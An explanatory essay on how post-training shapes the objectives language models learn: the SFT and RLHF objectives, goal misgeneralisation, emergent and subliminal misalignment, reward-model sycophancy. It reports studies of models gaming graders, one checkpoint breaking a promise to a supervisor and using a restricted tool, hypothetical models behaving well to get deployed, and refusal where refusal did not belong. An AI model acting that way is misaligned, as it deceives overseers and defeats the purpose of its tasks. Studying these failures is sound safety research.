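# How Reward Design, Fine-Tuning Data and Commercial Metrics Shape the Objectives AI Models Learn

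## How a language model is trained and what it means for it to have an objective

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers make most of their decisions about the model's behaviour during post-training. They pick example answers for the model to imitate, set up scores that make some answers more likely than others, and consult commercial metrics when choosing which version to train further or release.

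All of these stand in for what the developers want, and a model can learn the stand-in instead. The difference may not show until the model is used in a situation its training did not cover.

### One prompt through the stages

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. This is normal for a model trained only to continue documents, since many web pages ramble in the same way.

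The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect pairs of prompts and responses and train the model to imitate the responses. For this prompt, the response might be one sentence that names Bush and gives his dates in office. After training on enough of these pairs, the model responds to a question by answering it and then stops.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, usually several to the same prompt. A grader scores each one, and the training algorithm makes highly scored answers more likely and poorly scored ones less likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the name against an answer key, or another language model. It can also be a reward model, which developers train on people's comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. An answer-key program checks only for "Bush", while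 a reward model also picks up people's tastes in length and tone. Tülu 3 405B, which went through the whole process, answers Lambert's prompt in two sentences that name Bush, mention his two terms and give the dates.

Lambert points out that fine-tuning pushes the model towards one particular text, token by token, while learning from human preferences works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Learning from preferences doesn't require anyone to write the ideal answer, but someone must be able to score answers, and many of the problems start with that scoring.

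Companies follow roughly this order in practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT updates as fine-tuning on ideal responses, written by humans or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on reward signals (scores of any kind) from several sources. The relative size of the stages can be seen in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers documented each stage in *Olmo 3* (2025). According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its 7-billion-parameter reasoning version started from a base model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. Post-training then used about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The pairs were used for direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement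 learning can take a lot of computing even with relatively few prompts. Lambert puts it at 147,000 GPU-hours for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, about 5% of the total, and reports that the share at leading laboratories has been growing since.

### The two training objectives

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the chosen response, and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable numbers. Supervised fine-tuning looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

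$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The objective is to make each token of the chosen response as probable as possible, given the prompt and the response up to that point. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes this objective as a loss to minimise, multiplying each response token's term by one and each prompt token's term by zero, so that the model is trained to write answers but not users' questions. This weighting is the usual choice, though *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested others across 525 models. The formula has no term for truth or helpfulness, so if the chosen response contains a mistake, training makes the mistake more probable along with the rest of the response.

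Reinforcement learning from human feedback has a different target. Call the model being trained the policy, $\pi$, the saved starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the score $r$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

averaged over the training prompts. The left-hand term is the expected reward of the model's own answers. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take an answer the new model writes, find the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes that answer than the starting model did, and average over many answers. The result is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as the new model drifts towards text the old one would rarely have produced.

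The starting model is usually the fine-tuned one, so it already writes fluently and follows instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as both a language prior and a trust region (a zone within which the optimiser may move), with $\beta$ setting how strongly moving away is penalised. The penalty is needed because the score is imperfect, and an unrestrained optimiser tends to engage in reward hacking, earning high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task.

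For a fixed reward, the best possible policy $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives a blunt answer 90% of the time and a warm one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the blunt answer 0 and the warm one 1. The warm answer rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, to 45% with $\beta = 0.5$, and to more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. The reward is the same each time, so someone who knows only what a developer rewarded knows rather little about the resulting model. An answer that had zero probability under the starting model would stay at zero whatever the value of $\beta$.

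Plenty of training runs drop the penalty. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had none, and relied on other limits to keep the model from wandering.

### Intended, proxy and learned objectives

People use "objective" to mean three different things when they discuss training. The intended objective is what the developers want the model to do. The proxy objective is the measurable substitute they train it on. The learned objective is the goal that best explains and predicts what the trained model does, including in new situations.

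Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, distinguish a ground-truth reward $r_G$, which captures the intended behaviour, from a proxy $r_P$, which training uses. They regard proxies as largely unavoidable. Even graders that look objective are incomplete, since mathematics graders usually check only the final answer and coding graders run tests that cannot cover every case. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. A mismatch between the proxy and the ground truth can also help. Shang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that giving a mediocre answer a lower score than it deserves can speed up training, because the model no longer gets stuck producing it.

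In the example of the presidents, a developer wants truthful answers and uses raters' approval as the reward. The raters are in a hurry, like precise dates, and do not look them up. A model that invents dates now scores well, so the proxy rewards false answers when the developer intended to reward truthful ones.

Suppose the same developer had perfect raters who checked everything, but every training question happened to concern a past year. "Say what is true" and "always supply a name" would then earn identical scores on every question. If the model were later asked who will be president in 2090, the first policy would have it say that it doesn't know, while the second would have it name someone. The learned objective could therefore differ from the proxy even though the scoring was faultless.

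A better grader fixes the invented dates but not the 2090 problem, which requires more varied questions.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

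The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles competently, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but its goal does not. Checking the agent's score is an easy way to distinguish this from a badly specified reward. A model exploiting a bad reward scores highly while doing the wrong thing, whereas this agent scored poorly on the reward it was trained on.

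Raw success rates can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of randomised levels. A baseline agent that ignored the coin still got it in 55.50% of them by bumping into it accidentally. The 3.63-point difference may exist only because the standard agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both fixes required knowing which two features had appeared together in training. Listing the features that might be confused in this way is much harder for a language model that answers questions on every subject than for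 a game.

### Is reward the thing a model wants?

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the researcher Alex Turner argues that training agents to maximise reward through reinforcement learning does not generally make them reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over finishing its task when it can have only one.

His reasoning starts from the fact that reward adjusts the network so that whatever led to a rewarded action happens more readily in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the rubbish-spotting and rubbish-grabbing that came before it. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but thoughts about the button never preceded a press, so training has given it no drive to seize the button.

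Turner accepts the objection that training selects for high reward, but adds that it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanied reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but the creatures it produced don't mainly pursue it. CoinRun fits his account fairly well, since the agent gave up 10 points by running past the coin.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied in the comments that if a system understands the world well, a policy like "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to outscore one that just tries to do the task, and training will favour it. Training would favour the policy that just tries to do the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the thread, answered that training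 does not always favour the higher-scoring policy, because other pressures can favour a simpler one that scores slightly worse.

Christiano's point seems strongest for language models. Turner was reasoning mostly about agents that know nothing about reward when training begins, and he said in the essay that he had not yet analysed how pretrained language models differ. Pretraining exposes these models to text about graders and test suites, so thoughts about scoring can be reinforced from the first reward. OpenAI has reported that reasoning about how a task is graded increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. This is consistent with Turner's mechanism but weakens his forecast, because "whatever led to the reward" can now include guessing what the grader will reward.

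### Reading an objective from behaviour

A trained network contains no line of code that states its goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat "motivation" as a model of the AI's inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions, without claiming that the AI contains anything resembling a motivation. Langosco and colleagues take a similar approach with a formal test of whether a system's path is better explained by assuming that it is pursuing some reward or that it is following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of goal pursuit at 99.99% for a path that headed for the goal's old location and about 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable for anything large.

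Good behaviour in training does not show which goal a model has, because many different goals can produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that seeks reward, a model that behaves well so that it will be deployed and can then pursue something else, and a model with a patchwork of narrower habits. Under their simplified account of training, all three can earn the maximum score. If the reward is flawed, a model with the motivation the developers intended earns less than the maximum, so training is less likely to produce that motivation.

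Evidence therefore has to come from situations in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" had led to the same behavior, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

Language models are harder to study, because they can recognise a test and can act on a belief without mentioning it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) worked around this by changing what the model believes. They took checkpoints (saved copies) from an o3 training run at OpenAI and trained two versions of each on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave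 each version a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use the tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* explains why it matters to set the grader against a rival authority. A model that reads only that graders like some feature might use it because it infers that users like it too, or because the feature is on its mind. The researchers also tried the method on models they had made loyal to the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

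This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on what it expected to score well. It does not show that the model cares about reward in Turner's sense, since breaking the promise also finished the task. One transcript comes closer to showing that. When asked for a random odd number, a late checkpoint noticed a stray note that the grader rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. The researchers hand-picked that example. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so neither result describes the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, because a model may reason about graders in coding tasks but rarely in ordinary conversation.

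## Choosing fine-tuning examples and what models learn from them beyond the intended lesson

Developers usually assemble their fine-tuning examples from datasets that different people built for different purposes, such as teaching the model to solve mathematics problems, write code, refuse dangerous requests or give its own name. The mix for Tülu 3, an open family of models from the research institute Ai2, has about 940,000 prompts. Roughly 11,000 of them come from coconot, a dataset meant to teach the model to challenge a user's false premise, and only 220 concern the model's identity.

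Each dataset tends to have its own vocabulary, layout and style of answer. If formal wording appears mostly in a coding dataset, then formal wording predicts code, and fine-tuning strengthens that association along with the ones the developers wanted. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) named the problem after the separate chunks of data that produce these accidental correlations. The problem resembles the one in CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand wall always appeared together.

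Their clearest case comes from coconot, where about 250 examples correct a false claim about an invention. For example, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer is that he didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. The developers wanted the model to reject false claims, but those examples always answered this form of question with a denial, so a model could fit them without checking the claim.

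### Searching for misplaced behaviour with SURF

To find such failures before users do, Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures). It needs no access to a model's internals or training data. An auditor writes a rubric for a behaviour that would be wrong in context, such as telling users they are mistaken when they are right, and the program then runs a loop:

1. It draws up to five attributes from a long list ("The query is in Russian" is one), and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
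2. The model under test answers, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Each attribute gets a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
4. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

An attribute found in two kept prompts that scored 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, so the program draws it more than twice as often as one found only in a prompt that scored 75. The researchers typically ran 15 of these searches in parallel because each one converges on different failures.

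They tested seven models for five behaviours. The table gives the percentage of 75 final outputs in which a behaviour appeared where it didn't belong. "Analysis" means concentrating on a task while ignoring, for example, the user's distress.

| Model | Refusal | Contradicting the user | Analysis | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
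| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The search looked for prompts that make models fail, so these rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. They show that failures were easy to find in nearly every model. Most failures were also fairly stable under rewording. When the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and sampled 100 answers to each version, failure rates were still in the tens of percent in most experiments. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) made the Claude models fail much less often, so people using the Claude app probably see fewer of these failures than the table suggests.

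Haiku 4.5 sometimes denied that correct sums were correct. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It denied that 2+5=7 in all 20 trials when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but in none of the 20 trials when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers found no clear pattern in which wordings caused this error. Anthropic's fine-tuning data is not public, so outsiders can't search it for the examples responsible.

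### Tracing a failure to its training examples with TURF

Ai2 has released all of Tülu 3's training data, so a tool called TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) can search it for possible causes of the model's failures. Before examining any failures, TURF has a language model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, then groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For each failure, one language model describes the bad response without seeing the rubric, and another picks the descriptions that best explain the violation. TURF then finds the 1,000 closest response descriptions in the training data and counts how many came from each kind of prompt. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

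Highly formal vocabulary was the trigger for unrequested code, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 also sometimes wrongly attributed other organisations' models to Ai2. TURF traced this error to the identity prompts, which means that 220 examples out of 940,000 were enough to create a false general rule.

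Some of these habits lower test scores. The mathematics dataset numinamath makes up 6.8% of the mix. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts but only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics sets. Sympy, a Python library for algebra, appears in 65% of numinamath's responses. Tülu 3 cannot run sympy, so it sometimes invents the output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more and got fewer answers right. They also restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data-extraction tasks in the mix, which ask for one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on this mix, barely changed.

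TURF finds only correlations, so the researchers also retrained models on altered data. Models trained with fewer false-invention examples, or with added examples that confirmed true inventions, rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Leaving out the rest of coconot also lowered the rate of wrong rejections, so a habit can depend on several datasets.

The retraining did not include reinforcement learning, but Tülu 3's checkpoints suggest that these habits generally survive later training stages. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, in ways the researchers could not predict. The habits also appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions.

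### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The Tülu 3 mix is ordinary data that developers assembled to make a good assistant. Other researchers have built narrow datasets and found effects much further from the subject of the examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) says Betley's group discovered it by accident.

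The broad effect was unexpected, although the code was deliberately flawed. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, had a language model judge which of two datasets looked more like real post-training data, and the insecure code rated far below a sample from Tülu 3. Ordinary data can also have unwelcome effects, as Anthropic found when business-skills training made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

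Li and colleagues repeated the insecure-code fine-tuning on four open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models 2,000 real chatbot prompts and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil). The fine-tuned models averaged 27.7, more than half the 49.9 that the same models averaged without fine-tuning when instructed to behave maliciously.

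How much misalignment fine-tuning produces depends heavily on the format of the data. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as Python functions that return the advice, and rewrote insecure code as answers to someone seeking advice. For the same content, the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational format. Much of the gap is probably because the questions used to test for misalignment are also conversational.

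Response length can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

Another reason percentages from different papers are hard to compare is that a single misalignment rate changes with the judge, the threshold and the test questions, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. The paper adds that models with similar totals can misbehave in quite different ways. The judge used by Li and colleagues agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of about 0.6). Emergent misalignment has appeared in so many models and datasets that its existence seems well established to me, but its size in any one of them is not.

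### Old bird names and a nineteenth-century persona

Betley and colleagues later built a harmless dataset in which each example asks for a species of bird. The answer is one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century. The researchers call such results weird generalisation. They found a much weaker effect in an open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B.

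In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) did get a large effect from Qwen3-8B by adding ordinary examples. They began each of 600 old-name prompts with "Michael:" and added up to 20,000 prompts that began with "James:" or "Alice:" and had answers from the same book that are still in use. They then asked general questions, such as how many states the US has. With the old names alone, 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael had a nineteenth-century persona. With the current names added, the figure was 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it. The persona rarely appeared in answers to anyone else.

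The language model that judged the answers was lenient. When the researchers checked 220 of its positive verdicts on Gemma, the main human rater agreed with 55.5% of them. The true rates may therefore be much lower, but this overcounting is too small to explain a ninefold rise.

The harmless data makes the effect stronger because it makes the name Michael a better predictor of the archaic answers than a question about birds. In the old-name examples, the name and the question always occur together, so either could predict those answers. The added examples include the question but neither the name nor the archaic answers.

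Checking fine-tuning datasets one at a time can miss most of the misalignment they cause when mixed. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were reward hacking and the rest were the model's own normal answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7%.

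### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A researcher tells a model, the "teacher", that it loves cats, for example, and has it continue lists of numbers. The researcher filters out anything related to the trait, then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. The student then names cats more often when asked about its favourite animal.

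Clarke and colleagues measured the effect with a trait that is easy to detect. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered the other users in German. They also tested a teacher model that favored owls. Training a student on 10,000 of its lists raised the student's preference for owls by 0.4 percentage points, while training on those lists plus 100,000 plain ones raised it by 49.8 points. Both figures exclude any rise that also occurred for other names.

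Blank and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it uses to represent text at each step of its computation. The instruction to love cats shifts the activations by a roughly constant amount, known as a steering vector. Students trained on the teacher's lists developed a shift in nearly the same direction. Adding that shift to an untouched model made it favour cats, and cancelling it in a student removed more than half of the learned preference. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's shift while it was writing the lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

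Published demonstrations of subliminal learning typically use tens of thousands of lists. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small datasets lack the necessary information, and found that the trait is present in them but obscured by random sampling. It used a simplified student that could learn only a steering vector. A few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token, but tens of thousands still left it well short when it was trained only on the tokens the teacher had happened to pick.

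Subliminal learning usually fails when the teacher and student are different models, but a method called logit-linear selection can get around this limit. It starts with existing pairs of better and worse answers, none written to convey the trait, and keeps those for which a trait-inducing prompt most increases a teacher's preference for the better answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait more than training on random pairs did, and that the effect carried over to different student models. Data of unknown origin may therefore be a risk even when the teacher and student are different models.

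How much of this happens in commercial training is unclear. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original network unchanged. Blank and colleagues saw no transfer in three models when they updated the whole network. When Clarke and colleagues updated the whole network in Gemma, the trait appeared but faded in most runs.

### What the competing explanations predict

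Pretraining exposes a model to the writing of many kinds of people. According to the persona account, fine-tuning on insecure code makes the model more likely to write as a malicious character would, because such a character might well write that code. The account predicts that the model will also do other things the character would do, even on distant subjects. This fits the bird-name results very well. Li and colleagues also cite work by Miles Wang and colleagues, who found features for a "misaligned persona" in a model's activations and could use them to steer its misbehaviour. The number lists are harder to explain this way, since they don't suggest any particular author to a reader.

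Li and colleagues prefer to treat emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves most like its training examples on prompts that resemble them. They measured resemblance before fine-tuning by comparing the model's activations on each test prompt with its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts further from the training data tended to get less harmful answers, and the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

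They argue that this counts against the persona account, because models that were simply told to be evil showed no such pattern, with an average correlation of −0.08 across four models. I don't find the average very convincing, because it combines +0.69 for Gemma with −0.66 for Olmo, and Olmo's figure after insecure-code training was almost identical, at −0.65. A persona could also appear more strongly on prompts that resemble the ones that produced it. The result does rule out a simple version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character everywhere.

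Clarke and colleagues offer a mathematical version of the correlation account for their mixtures. The share of the trait that a student shows to Michael is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples from the source with the trait, $n_c$ the number of clean ones, and $q$ how closely the clean tasks match the others, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the name. Using their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 trait examples alone give 3%, and adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples gives 76%. The German experiment gave 0% and 72%. Since the researchers chose the constants for illustration, the closeness means little, but the formula also predicts that unrelated clean data will not help. That held for the number lists and the bird names. For the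 reward-hacking examples, general instruction data still had some effect.

A geometric account explains side effects by how a model represents traits internally. Blank and colleagues predict that a trait will transfer through number lists if adding its steering vector to the model before fine-tuning is enough to produce it. They tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.75 between the steering effect and transfer. Four animals whose vectors had no effect did not transfer. The account also explains why transfer between different models usually fails, because each model represents the same trait differently.

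Geometric methods have been less successful with misalignment. Li and colleagues found that harmful datasets did not all push Olmo in a common direction, as earlier work had suggested they would. The directions learned from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

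These accounts overlap more than their advocates suggest. For example, a correlation in the data could strengthen a persona that is stored as a direction in the activations. Correlation alone seems enough to explain Tülu 3's habits. The geometric account has the best evidence on number lists, while the explanation for insecure code's effects remains contested. Ye and colleagues have since built 6,575 datasets with side effects, partly so that researchers can test such theories on more than a few dozen examples.

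### The same data with different training methods

Side effects depend on the training method as well as the examples. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used six methods to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ordinary task data, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with correct solutions. Among other things, they tested how often the model chose answers typical of a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person. The table gives the results for GSM8K at the largest training sizes, 400,000 to 800,000 tokens.

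| Method | What it does | Shift towards these traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Imitates the correct answers | Clear |
| Direct preference optimisation | Favours better answers over worse ones | Clear |
| Inoculation prompting | Imitates, but some prompts explicitly request bad behaviour | Clear |
| Conditional fine-tuning | Imitates, with a label such as "safe" before the prompt | Some |
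| Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) | Imitates and also favours better answers over worse ones | None measurable |
| KL-regularised fine-tuning | Imitates, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | None measurable |

With less training, most differences were too small to distinguish from noise. Scores for truthfulness and toxicity stayed fairly stable throughout, so training on correct mathematics solutions had not made the model generally worse.

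The results for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, are less consistent. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that supervised fine-tuning left models among the most vulnerable, but in their GSM8K averages, attacks succeeded less often after supervised fine-tuning (8.5%) than after inoculation prompting (10.1%) or with the KL penalty (11.5%). ORPO had the lowest rate, at 6.8%, but at 800,000 tokens models trained with it solved only 60% of the mathematics problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting.

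Unlike the other methods, ORPO and direct preference optimisation also used unsafe answers as examples of what to avoid, which could account for some of ORPO's stability. Supervised fine-tuning and its KL-regularised version are a cleaner comparison because they used the same prompts and answers and differed only in the KL penalty. The penalty prevented the shift in personality, and nobody had to specify which traits to protect.

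## Choosing and weighting the reward signals

Fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes. Suppose a developer wants a model to give people honest and useful feedback on their writing. To score the answers, the developer could ask people to compare them, ask another language model to judge them against written principles, or write a checklist of what good feedback contains. For tasks such as coding, a program can check the answer instead. Companies often use several of these methods at once, so they have to decide how much weight to give each one.

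### Automatic checks

A coding grader typically runs the model's program on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. It might give a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but a program can pass without doing the job. If there are three tests for a sorting task, a program that stores the three expected outputs gets the same reward as one that sorts. Mathematics graders can also mark a correct answer wrong because they can't parse its format.

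Shang and colleagues found that partial credit, such as 0.6 for passing six tests out of ten, can hold training back when the model is much more likely to write a partly correct answer than a fully correct one. In the simplest version of their theory, the push that training gives an answer is its current probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the average. For example, a model might write a partly correct answer (reward 0.6) 30% of the time and a correct one (reward 1) 2% of the time, and otherwise earn nothing, for an average reward of 0.2. The partly correct answer then gets a push of 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.12 and the correct one only 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, so training strengthens the partly correct answer more than seven times as fast.

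### Human comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

No program can test whether feedback on a poem is good, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then turn those choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer a positive strength $s$ and assumes that answers win in proportion to their strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

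Writing each strength as $s = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} \quad\text{and so}\quad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

The gap in reward between answers A and B is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. If they choose A half the time, the gap is zero, and if they choose it 73% of the time, the gap is about 1. A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of $\ln(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

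The formula doesn't record why people chose an answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that when two answers are equally good but only one agrees with the user, raters pick that one in 60% of comparisons. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so a reward model that fits their choices perfectly gives agreement a bonus of that size. An answer that corrects the user must then score more than 0.41 higher on everything else to earn the higher reward. A preference for long answers or headings affects the reward in the same way.

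With a weak KL penalty, optimisation can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that initially wrote the two answers equally often would end up writing the agreeing one 98% of the time.

Raters' choices are also only a rough guide to what they value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that people in a hurry rely on superficial features and judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses by whichever aspect stands out. When raters are unsure but have to choose, their choice may not reflect any preference. The paper recommends letting them answer "unsure" without penalty.

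*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that five to ten easily named tastes, such as raters favouring several paragraphs under headers, account for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets.

### Sycophancy and other biases in reward models

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* when such a preference makes the reward model favour agreement with a false belief. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer across all pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, the learned reward favours agreement on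 average exactly when this average is positive.

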